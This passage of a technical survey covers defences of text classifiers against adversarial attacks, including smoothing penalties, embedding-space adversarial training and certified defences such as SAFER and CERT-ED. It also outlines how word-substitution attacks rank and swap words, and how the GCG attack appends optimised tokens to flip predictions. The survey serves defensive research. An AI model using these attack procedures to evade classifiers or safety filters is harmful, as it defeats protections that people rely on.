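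The trace also determines the average divergence caused by random shifts of length $\epsilon$, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the trace divided by the number of coordinates. For a two-class classifier, the matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so with 1,536 coordinates a random shift causes on average 1/1,536 of the worst-case divergence.

### The two-class linear case

For a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$, let $p$ be the probability of the positive class. Then

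$$H = p(1 - p)\, w w^\top, \qquad \lambda_1 = p(1-p)\,\|w\|^2$$

The top eigenvector is $w$ rescaled to length 1. The product $Hd = p(1-p)(w \cdot d)\,w$ lies along $w$, so a single power iteration finds the eigenvector, up to sign, from almost any random start. The same holds for a deep two-class network at small radii, with the gradient of its logit difference in place of $w$.

The next table uses the earlier example, in which doubling the weights left the decision boundary at distance 1. Its last two columns give the exact divergence for shifts towards the boundary.

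| Weight norm | Probability of correct label | Squared length of loss gradient | Top eigenvalue of $H$ | Divergence, radius 0.1 | Divergence, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.0022 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.0016 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.000007 | 0.021 | 0.0001 | 0.69 |

At a small radius, smoothing has a milder form of double backpropagation's weakness, because the penalty shrinks as confidence grows even though the boundary doesn't move. From the first row to the last, the squared gradient falls nearly 8,000-fold and the top eigenvalue about 20-fold. At radius 1 the trend reverses. The shifted prediction is 50–50 in every row, so the divergence between it and the clean prediction grows as the clean prediction becomes more confident. A classifier therefore can't reduce this penalty by scaling up its logits and has to move the boundary away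 or become less confident.

However, the search can choose the direction that changes the classifier's output less. The random draw determines whether $Hd$ points along $w$ or against it, and the quadratic formula gives both directions the same value. With a weight norm of 4 and a radius of 1, the shift towards the boundary gives a divergence of 0.60, while the opposite shift makes the classifier more confident and gives only 0.05. Further iterations don't correct this, because they keep the direction set by the random draw. Each training step makes a new draw, so both directions occur over time, but at a large radius about half of the shifts have little effect.

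### SMART: smoothing for a pre-trained transformer

*SMART* uses the symmetrised divergence $D(P\|Q) + D(Q\|P)$, which for small shifts is about $r^\top H r$, twice the one-sided value. It also limits each coordinate of the shift separately, so the allowed region is a box rather than a ball.

A training step begins by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$, to every embedding coordinate. The noise is necessary because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean point. The algorithm then computes this gradient at the noisy point, divides it by its largest coordinate, takes a step of size $10^{-3}$ and clips every coordinate to within $10^{-5}$ of its original value. The step is 100 times the allowed distance, so any coordinate with a sizeable gradient ends up at the limit. The published settings use only one such step. Training then adds the divergence at the resulting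 point to the loss, with a weight of 1, 3 or 5.

The method's other component, the proximal term, penalises divergence between the current model's predictions on the unshifted text and those of a running average of earlier versions of the model. This limits how much each update can change the model, which helps preserve what it learned in pre-training. Jukić and Šnajder have a similar aim in JacHess, where they penalise a layer less if it was already less smooth after pre-training.

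A result for *SMART* as a whole may therefore not be due to smoothing. On RTE, a small dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the full method and smoothing alone each raised BERT's accuracy by 7.7 points, and the proximal term alone raised it by 7.3.

*SMART*'s radius may also be too small for the penalty to have much effect through the shift alone. In the linear example with a weight norm of 4 and 1,536 coordinates, the largest possible divergence within the box is below one ten-millionth. A transformer would have to be far steeper than this example for the penalty to matter beside the ordinary loss. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, may add to the penalty. If the two predictions come from passes with different parts switched off, they differ even without a shift, and the penalty then also rewards consistency under dropout.

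### Adversarial training on embeddings

Adversarial training also shifts the embeddings, but it looks for the shift that most increases the loss on the true label:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x_n + \delta, y_n; \theta)$$

Miyato and colleagues' version for text takes one step of length $\epsilon$ along the loss gradient $g$ and adds the loss at the shifted point to the ordinary loss. To first order, the shifted loss is $L + \epsilon\|g\|$, so when $\epsilon$ is small the method acts like a penalty on the gradient's norm rather than its square. Because training computes the actual loss at the shifted point, it needs no second derivatives, and it responds to curvature when $\epsilon$ is larger. In the two-class linear case, the shift lies on the same line as in smoothing but always lowers the correct label's probability.

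Adversarial and virtual adversarial training both changed which words have similar embeddings, which matters for word swaps. Language-model pre-training gives "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences. In the ordinary IMDB classifier, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It fell to 19th place after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. Training a classifier to keep its prediction stable around "good" would favour moving "bad" further away.

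A single step may miss the worst shift when the loss surface is curved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps uphill, returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it, and updates the weights using only the final point. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses the intermediate points too. Every backward pass can supply gradients for the weights as well as the embeddings, so FreeLB averages the weight gradients over all $K$ points before making one update. It also keeps the same dropout pattern for all $K$ passes, since otherwise each step would climb the loss surface of a different network.

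Zhu and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, by running a 2,000-step search for the largest rise in loss near examples that all the models classified correctly. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the median rise was 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0128 after PGD training and 0.0001 after FreeLB. The PGD model's rise was about 20 times the ordinary model's, but its lower confidence alone could account for this, because loss gradients grow as confidence falls. Its median loss on unaltered text was 0.0436, against 0.0005 for the ordinary model. The FreeLB model's loss on unaltered text was close to the ordinary model's, so its smaller rise is better evidence that its loss changes more gradually near these examples.

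An attacker who can shift embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, as Zhu and colleagues claim, only if the allowed region contains the embeddings of the replacement words. One of their checks used a radius of 1% of the length of the vector formed by joining all the text's embeddings. For six tokens with embeddings of equal length, that radius is about 2.4% of the length of one embedding. A synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the original word would be far outside it, at a distance of 77% of the length of one embedding.

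Other methods reshape the region to bring it closer to real words. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, keep only the largest shifts in a review and turn each one towards a single neighbouring word. Their altered reviews were closer to natural text than the standard method's, as measured by a language model's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity was 119.0 for their reviews, 122.5 for the standard method's and 117.9 for the originals. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes two later variants. TAVAT controls the size of the shift for each token instead of setting one limit for the whole text, and DNE trains on random mixtures of a word's embedding and those of its synonyms.

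### The methods side by side

In the table, one pass means a forward and a backward run through the network. Ordinary training takes one per step.

| Method | What training penalises | Response to curvature | Does the penalty need the true label? | Passes per training step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | Squared length of the loss gradient | None | Yes | 1, plus a backward run through the first backward run | Rising confidence shrinks the penalty while the boundary stays put |
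| Virtual adversarial training | Largest divergence within a radius | Only at larger radii | No | $K + 2$, usually 3 | It reinforces wrong predictions, and the search may head away from the boundary |
| *SMART* | Symmetrised divergence in a small box, plus change from earlier models | Very little at the published radius | No | About 3, plus a forward run of the averaged model | The smoothing term may be too small to matter |
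| One-step adversarial training | Loss at one shifted point | Only at larger radii | Yes | 2 | One step may miss the worst shift |
| FreeLB | Average loss at $K$ shifted points | Only at larger radii | Yes | $K$ | It can't use unlabelled text, and its cost grows with $K$ |

Li and colleagues combine the two penalties by adding *SMART*'s smoothing term and an input-gradient penalty to the same objective. They leave out *SMART*'s proximal term.

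### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces power iteration with an exact calculation. For $C$ classes, a $C \times C$ matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $H$, and its top eigenvector gives the worst direction. Building this matrix takes one gradient per class, which is little computation for positive and negative reviews but much more for the 55 news topics in one of Miyato and colleagues' datasets.

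Wei and colleagues object that a shift chosen to raise the loss often leaves the top class unchanged. This objection doesn't support using $H$ when there are only two classes, because the loss-based search and the search using $H$ then follow the same line. Their method also trains on the true label at the shifted point. The shift follows an eigenvector, whose sign is arbitrary, and the published algorithm doesn't choose between the two directions, so some shifts may make the example easier to classify. All their experiments are on images.

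Liu and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain language models rather than train them. They score each token by how strongly a small change in its embedding can move the model's final hidden state in the direction that most alters the prediction. In token-deletion tests, scores based on the whole distribution did significantly better than established gradient-based attributions in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations. A smoothing penalty acts on the same sensitivities, so it should change such scores directly.

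Recent work on text classifiers still uses the older objectives. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* compares PGD and FreeLB with other defences, and *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) applies adversarial training to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates only a small share of a model's weights. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), a classifier for Chinese scholarly texts, uses the one-step method. The paper acknowledges that stronger methods may work better but avoids them because they can add settings to tune, lengthen training and complicate the code.

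## Do these methods stop word-substitution attacks?

These methods only partly stop word-substitution attacks. Training on small shifts of the embeddings makes a classifier harder to fool with word swaps, but in most published tests attackers still succeed on about half or more of the texts that the classifier would otherwise get right. One likely reason is that a word swap moves an embedding much further than the training does.

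### How far a swap moves an embedding

Researchers often look for synonyms among counter-fitted word vectors, which place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) counts two words as synonyms if their vectors are at most 0.5 apart. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Morris and colleagues point out that, for vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of $c$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$. For such vectors, *SAFER*'s limit is a distance of 0.63.

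Embedding-space training usually covers much shorter distances. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.01 as a typical radius, which limits the combined shift of all the words in a text. Suppose a classifier's embeddings had length 1 and the same spacing as the counter-fitted vectors. One swap could then move the text by 0.63, which is 63 times the radius. Twenty swaps could move it by $\sqrt{20} \times 0.63$, or about 2.8, which is 280 times the radius. Real classifiers have embeddings of other lengths, so the ratios will differ.

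Enlarging the ball brings in a word's synonyms, but also many words that are not synonyms. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran an embedding-space search for about 30 steps from a news item about Tiger Woods, then replaced each shifted embedding with the nearest real word. Part of the result read "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors". *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) also argues that a ball of fixed radius often fails to match the region where a word's substitutes lie. Its method, ASCC, instead searches among weighted averages of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms.

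### How researchers measure robustness

Most word-substitution attacks first rank the words by their importance to the prediction, for example by deleting each one in turn. They then work down the ranking, trying replacements and keeping those that most reduce the probability of the correct label, until the prediction flips or no permitted changes remain. Attacks differ mainly in where the replacements come from. TextFooler uses counter-fitted neighbours and PWWS uses the WordNet dictionary, while BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT to propose words that fit the context.

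Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests, BERT correctly labelled the topics of 94.5% of news stories in the AG News dataset, but only 19.1% under TextFooler, which is an attack success rate of about 80%. Li and colleagues also count the attacker's queries to the classifier, since a defence may slow attacks without preventing them.

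All these numbers depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. Li and colleagues required a sentence-similarity score of at least 0.84 and allowed at most 50 candidate replacements per word. Attackers could change up to 30% of the words in a news story (about 13 words in a story of average length in their data) and 10% in an IMDB review (about 21 words in an average review).

Results also depend on whether the defender trained on the attack used in the test. Many earlier papers tested only against the attack used in training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, call improvement against that attack "hardly surprising", so they also tested their own defence against four others.

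### Training on real substitutions

Yoo and Qi's method, A2T (short for "attacking to training"), avoids the distance problem by training on real words. After one ordinary pass through the training data, it repeats the following steps for three more passes:

1. Take a training text and rank its words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding. This needs only one forward and one backward run, whereas TextFooler runs the classifier again for each deleted word.
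2. Replace words in that order with counter-fitted neighbours, rejecting any that change the part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar.
3. Continue until successful adversarial examples amount to 20% of the training set.
4. Train on the original texts and the adversarial examples, all with their true labels.

A2T's attack took 5,988 seconds to run on 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against BERT before and after A2T training. Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp are also review datasets, and PSO is an attack that takes its replacement words from the HowNet dictionary.

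| Attack | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T's own (used in training) | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 |

A2T clearly helped on IMDB, even against attacks that use other sources of synonyms. On Rotten Tomatoes, which has only 8,500 short training texts, it did little against any unseen attack except PSO. TextFooler's two-point rise on Yelp could easily be chance in a sample of 1,000 reviews, but the result rules out a large improvement.

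TextFooler still succeeded on 66.0% of IMDB reviews, while A2T's attack succeeded on only 12.7%. Both attacks choose replacements from neighbours in counter-fitted word embeddings, so unfamiliar vocabulary doesn't explain the difference. Yoo and Qi strictly limited meaning change in A2T's attack but ran TextFooler in its original form. Human raters found that TextFooler often changes the meaning, so some of its successes may not be genuine adversarial examples.

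Part of A2T's benefit may come simply from training on more varied text. Yoo and Qi also trained BERT on extra reviews that a language model had randomly reworded, with no attacker involved. On IMDB this alone reduced the success rate of A2T's attack from 42.9% to 29.5%, though it made no difference on Rotten Tomatoes.

Testing on a fixed set of adversarial examples can overstate a model's robustness. The A2T-trained model correctly labelled 94.0% of a set of IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT. But when TextFooler could search for new word swaps, it still fooled the A2T-trained model two times out of three. A2T training also raised a deletion-based score for LIME explanations of BERT.

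### Embedding shifts and word swaps compared

Li and colleagues tested ten existing defences and one of their own under the same limits, using BERT. They did not let defenders use the attackers' synonym lists, because defenders can't control which words a real attacker will choose. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the defences under attack.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
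|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Adding substituted texts to the training data | 38.6 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 31.0 | 45.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT shift embeddings within a small region during training, and all three improved robustness in every column. On IMDB they did better than training on substituted texts, even though that method used knowledge of the attack. Training with small shifts can therefore help against word swaps that fall well outside the trained region.

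FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB, removes the limit on the radius and takes more steps, so that training reaches further from the original text. They tested the effect of distance by varying the radius on AG News. With PGD, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% at a radius of 0.01 to 43.6% at 0.1 and 45.2% at 1. With FreeLB, it rose from 30.5% to 36.1% and then 45.8%. This is the best evidence that the usual radius is too small. FreeLB++ was most robust with 30 steps and got worse beyond that, perhaps because the shifted embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

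Some of these gains may come from overconfidence, since Li and colleagues didn't apply the temperature correction that Raina and colleagues later introduced. The comparison also leaves out double backpropagation and SMART. Of the methods it includes, TAVAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training) is the most similar to adversarial smoothing.

A later comparison by Formento and colleagues was less favourable. On Rotten Tomatoes, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 13.8% with ordinary training, 13.8% with A2T and 16.4% with FreeLB++. Under TextBugger, which can also misspell words, both defences did slightly worse than ordinary training. The texts were shorter than in Li and colleagues' tests, and the similarity limit was looser, at 0.5 instead of 0.84, so the attackers had more freedom.

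SemRoDe, the method the paper proposes, raised accuracy under TextFooler to about 39%. It first creates word-substituted versions of 10% of the training texts. Training then penalises the distance between two sets of the classifier's internal representations, those of the ordinary texts and those of the substituted texts. A model trained on BERT-Attack's substitutions reached 40.0% under TextFooler, so the benefit wasn't specific to one source of synonyms. SemRoDe took about 3.4 times as long as ordinary training, including the time to create the substitutions, while FreeLB++ took nearly 13 times as long.

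### Larger language models as classifiers

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) covers classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters. They were fine-tuned from two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, for tasks such as detecting spam and classifying film reviews. The main attack, GCG, uses gradients to search for ten tokens that flip the prediction when added to the end of the text. The tokens need not make sense, so this is a different threat from synonym swaps.

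Size alone didn't reliably protect the models. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. The Qwen2.5 models gained some robustness with size on IMDB but not on spam. Howe and colleagues cite one earlier study of a substitution attack, which found that robustness improved somewhat with size.

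Adversarial training worked much more consistently. Each round added 200 newly attacked texts, and on several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. As with A2T, the training protected unevenly against other kinds of attack. The protection carried over to a different method of choosing the tokens added at the end of the text. When attackers inserted tokens 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less. No model resisted tokens inserted at the beginning.

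Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. For a model of any given size, doubling both sides' computation favored the attacker. This advantage was smaller for larger models, and if the trend continued, defenders might eventually have the advantage. They suggest that shifting a model's internal representations could reduce the computation needed for adversarial training and help the defender, but they didn't test this.

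Word-level attacks still work against current specialised classifiers. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) tested five BERT-based models on the sentiment of Arabic tweets. Changing conjunctions reduced accuracy by up to 58%. Adversarial training made the models more robust overall, but they remained vulnerable to changes in individual characters.

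### Guarantees by majority vote

Unlike the defences described so far, a certificate protects against a stronger search, because it proves that no change within a stated set can alter the prediction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) was among the first papers to provide certificates against this kind of attack. Its method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the embeddings of all the permitted words and calculates, layer by layer, the range of outputs that the box could produce. The box also contains many points that match no permitted word, and this excess grows with each layer, so the method doesn't suit deep networks like BERT.

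Randomized smoothing treats the classifier as a black box. In *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues apply it to synonym swaps:

1. For every word, make a list of up to 100 words that chains of synonyms connect to it, including the word itself.
2. Make many copies of the text, replacing each word with a random member of its list.
3. Classify the copies and take a majority vote.
4. Calculate how many votes an attacker could change, and issue a certificate if that is too few to alter the result.

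If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the copies draw from the list for "movie" instead. When the two lists share 95% of their words, at most 5% of the draws at that position can differ. If $q_i$ is the smallest overlap between the list for word $i$ and the list for any of its synonyms, then swapping every word can change a label's share of the vote by at most

$$1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The winning label's lead must be more than twice this amount, because each vote an attacker moves from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. For the five words of "This is a wonderful film!" and overlaps of 0.95, the bound is 0.226, so the lead must exceed 0.452. If 90% of the copies vote "positive", the lead is 0.80, and one calculation certifies the prediction for all 59,049 versions of the review. If only 70% do, the lead is 0.40, which is too small to certify the prediction.

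With the same overlaps, a review of 239 words could never qualify, since the bound would be almost 1. The method works on long reviews because many overlaps are exactly 1. When a chain of synonyms contains fewer than 100 words, all its words have the same list, so swapping one for another doesn't affect the random copies.

Ye and colleagues used SAFER to certify 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT. SAFER's vote comes from a sample of copies of each review, so each certificate holds only with high probability, such as 99%. The certificate also covers only swaps from the known synonym list. In Li and colleagues' comparison, where attackers used another list, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 39.5%. On AG News, giving SAFER the attackers' list raised its accuracy from 31.8% to 46.6%.

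Voting can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the copies' logits to get the figures above. When they counted votes instead, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Nearly all the copies vote the same way, so a single swap often leaves the count unchanged, and the attacker can't tell whether it helped. Overconfidence in a model blocks attacks in much the same way.

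### Certificates without a synonym list

RanMASK, a method from 2021, hides random words instead of replacing them, so its certificate covers any replacement word. *RobustMask* (2025), which extends the idea to search ranking, gives the intuition: if an attacker changes a few words and the defender hides most of the text, few of the changed words will remain visible. For a text of $n$ words with $s$ left visible, an attacker who changes $d$ words can affect at most this share of the copies:

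$$1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

If each copy of a 40-word news story shows only four words, changing five words in the story affects at most 43% of the copies. If the classifier originally gave 95% of the copies the correct label, at least 52% still get it. That is still a majority, so the prediction doesn't change. Changing six words could affect 49% of the copies, which might leave only 46% with the correct label.

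*MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's median number of certified changes on AG News was one when it hid 40% of the words and five when it hid 90%. But RanMASK's published calculation is less strict than the example. It assumes that copies showing the changed words voted for the correct label about as often as the others. An attacker would choose influential words such as "wonderful", and copies showing those words probably voted for the correct label more often than average, so the attacker could remove more votes than the formula allows. *MaskPure* uses the same approximation for its own certificates.

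Inserting one extra word also falls outside the guarantees of SAFER and RanMASK. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, cover insertions, deletions and replacements together by randomly deleting words from each copy. If $p$ is the probability of deleting a word, $\mu_1$ a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote and $\mu_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the number of certified edits is

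$$r = \left\lfloor \log_p \left( 1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2} \right) \right\rfloor$$

With a deletion rate of 90% and shares of 0.95 and 0.05, this gives five edits. Even a unanimous vote gives only six. Deleting more words raises this limit but leaves the classifier with fewer words to classify.

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) had already offered separate certificates for synonym swaps, reordering, insertion and deletion. Huang and colleagues object that each certificate covers only some of the possible edits of its kind. They calculate that, for texts longer than two words, *Text-CRS* does not guarantee robustness to even one arbitrary edit.

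*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5, used as a classifier through ordinary queries. A language model first removes the less important words from the text. The method then makes copies of the text, hides random words in them and fills the gaps with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning has changed and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions for the rest.

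Its certificates are weaker than the name suggests. They apply to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original and might change which words are kept. They also use an approximation like RanMASK's. Finally, the proof requires the filled-in text to be the same whether or not an attacker changed a hidden word, but the method fills in synonyms of the hidden words, so changing one can change the filled-in text.

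| Method | Changes the certificate is meant to cover | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Any number of swaps from a known synonym list | 87.35% of IMDB reviews certified, with BERT |
| RanMASK | Replacement of up to $r$ words with any others | Median $r$ of 2 on IMDB, with RoBERTa |
| *Text-CRS* | Limited swaps, reorderings, insertions or deletions, each with its own certificate | Average certified accuracy of 81.7% |
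| CERT-ED | Up to $r$ insertions, deletions or replacements | Median $r$ of 2 on IMDB and 6 on spam emails, with RoBERTa |
| CluCERT | Replacement of up to $r$ words in the shortened text | Average $r$ of 1.58 on short film reviews and 3.51 on AG News, with ChatGPT-3.5 |

Two certified edits are far fewer than the 21 or so words that Li and colleagues let attackers change in an average IMDB review. Smoothed classifiers often withstand more edits than their certificates guarantee. Under attack by TextFooler, Huang and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier labelled 8.0% of IMDB reviews correctly without a defence, 53.0% with RanMASK and 54.0% with CERT-ED. However, they counted any attack that took more than ten minutes as a failure, and classifying 100 copies for every query slows attacks considerably. When Wang and colleagues attacked Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, TextBugger still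 succeeded on 29.8% of AG News stories with CluCERT and 47.1% with RanMASK.

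## Why would a more robust classifier have more faithful attributions?

Robustness training might make attributions more faithful by making the classifier more nearly linear, stopping it from relying on brittle features, or aligning its gradients with the direction to the nearest decision boundary. Each of these three arguments has a gap, and nearly all the evidence comes from images.

### Smooth functions and linear explanations

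Gradient times input treats the classifier as if it were linear. The score for a token is the change in output that would follow from setting its embedding to zero, if the slope stayed the same all the way. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure how far such predictions are from the truth. Their measure, infidelity, is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\big(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\right]$$

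where $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is a randomly chosen removal, such as blanking out part of an image. Lower is better.

When $\phi$ is the gradient, the error comes entirely from curvature. If the second derivatives never exceed $C$ in size between $x$ and $x - I$, the gradient mispredicts the change by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}C\|I\|^2$. With no curvature, the prediction is exact. Yeh and colleagues connect this to adversarial training by showing that, for a two-class classifier, the average adversarial loss is at most

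$$\mathbb{E}[L] + \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x f\|_* + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|\nabla_x^2 f(x + \delta)\|\Big]$$

They infer that adversarial training reduces both slope and curvature. This is reasonable but doesn't strictly follow, because a loss can be low while an upper bound on it stays high.

The more serious difficulty is that the curvature term covers only the ball of radius $\epsilon$, whereas faithfulness tests delete whole tokens. With an embedding of length 1 and the typical radius of 0.01, setting the embedding to zero moves it 100 times as far as the largest perturbation in training, and for the same curvature the largest possible error is 10,000 times as large. Training at that radius also puts little pressure on curvature, because the bound gives the slope a weight of 0.01 and the curvature a weight of 0.00005.

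Yeh and colleagues found lower infidelity after adversarial training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, even though their test blanked out whole square patches. SHAP, in the table below, estimates each pixel's average contribution across many combinations of pixels. The last row shows an attribution computed to minimise infidelity.

| Attribution | Infidelity, ordinary network | Infidelity, robust network |
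|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.42 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.78 | 0.21 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| Best possible for this test | 0.46 | 0.06 |

Infidelity is much lower in the robust network, but it falls by about the same factor for every attribution, including the one with the lowest possible infidelity. Gradient times input had about five times the minimum infidelity in the ordinary network and six times in the robust one. Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so it falls to a quarter if removing patches changes a network's output half as much. The robust network may be closer to linear, or its output may just change less when patches are removed, and we can't tell which from these scores.

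### A flat spot can make the attribution worse

A penalty that acts only at the data point can favour the less faithful of two attributions. Two functions of a single input, $f(x) = \tanh(3x)$ and $f(x) = 0.5x$, illustrate this at $x = 1$. The first rises steeply near zero and has levelled off by $x = 1$.

| | $\tanh(3x)$ | $0.5x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at $x = 1$ | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.03 | 0.5 |
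| Change in output when $x$ is set to 0 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Squared slope at $x = 1$ | 0.0009 | 0.25 |
| Largest change in output within 0.1 of $x = 1$ | 0.004 | 0.05 |

Gradient times input matches the effect of deletion exactly for the linear function but underestimates it by 97% for the saturated one. Yet a squared-slope penalty is nearly 300 times smaller for the saturated function. If the output is the score for the correct class, the saturated function also has the lower cross-entropy loss (0.31 against 0.47), so both terms that double backpropagation minimizes are lower for it.

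Penalising the largest change within a small radius doesn't help, as the last row shows. The linear function has the smaller change only when the radius exceeds about 0.76, roughly three-quarters of the way from $x = 1$ to zero. Penalising curvature at the data point doesn't help much either, because the size of the second derivative is only 0.18 at $x = 1$ but reaches 6.9 near $x = 0.22$.

If the whole output saturates, every token's score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. If tokens saturate separately, the ranking can be wrong. With $f(a, b) = \tanh(3a) + 0.5b$ and both inputs at 1, gradient times input gives $b$ a score of 0.5 and $a$ a score of 0.03. But deleting $a$ changes the output by 0.995, while deleting $b$ changes it by only 0.5, so $a$ should rank first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would give both inputs the right scores, so this problem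 is specific to attributions that use the slope at one point.

As real networks become more robust, their attributions can become more or less faithful. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers with double backpropagation at many strengths. For each image, they compared the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival with the sum of gradient times input for that difference. The two would be equal in a linear network without offsets. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the median size of the sum rose from about 40% of the median difference to almost 100% as the networks became more robust. For MNIST, it started near 100% and fell below 50% in the most robust networks. These are ratios of medians, so they don't show how well the two matched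 on any one image. Still, the MNIST result is what we would expect if a strong penalty had flattened the network around its data.

### Brittle features

Robust training can also completely change which features a classifier relies on, as it does in a simple model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In this model, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features each equal a small multiple of the label plus a lot of random noise.

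Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each has the same sign as the label only 51.6% of the time, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore use the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 turns the average from 0.04 to −0.04 and makes this classifier wrong almost every time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

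Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence that real image classifiers use such features. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, every image now looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on these images still had good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also help to predict the class of unaltered images.

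If an ordinary classifier relies on thousands of patterns that people can't see, a faithful attribution should look like noise. Less noise after robust training therefore doesn't show that attributions have become more faithful. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods for making explanations look more sensible may hide features that the model uses. They conclude that explanations can be both meaningful to people and faithful only if the training of the model changes too. On this view, robust training makes faithful attributions more plausible to people, but an attribution method that was inaccurate for the ordinary classifier may also be inaccurate for the robust one.

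In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, robust training makes the attribution shorter but no more faithful. Both classifiers are linear, so gradient times input gives the exact effect of deleting any feature in either one. A deletion test would still favour the robust classifier, because deleting its top-ranked feature removes its entire score, while deleting the other classifier's top-ranked feature typically removes about 1%.

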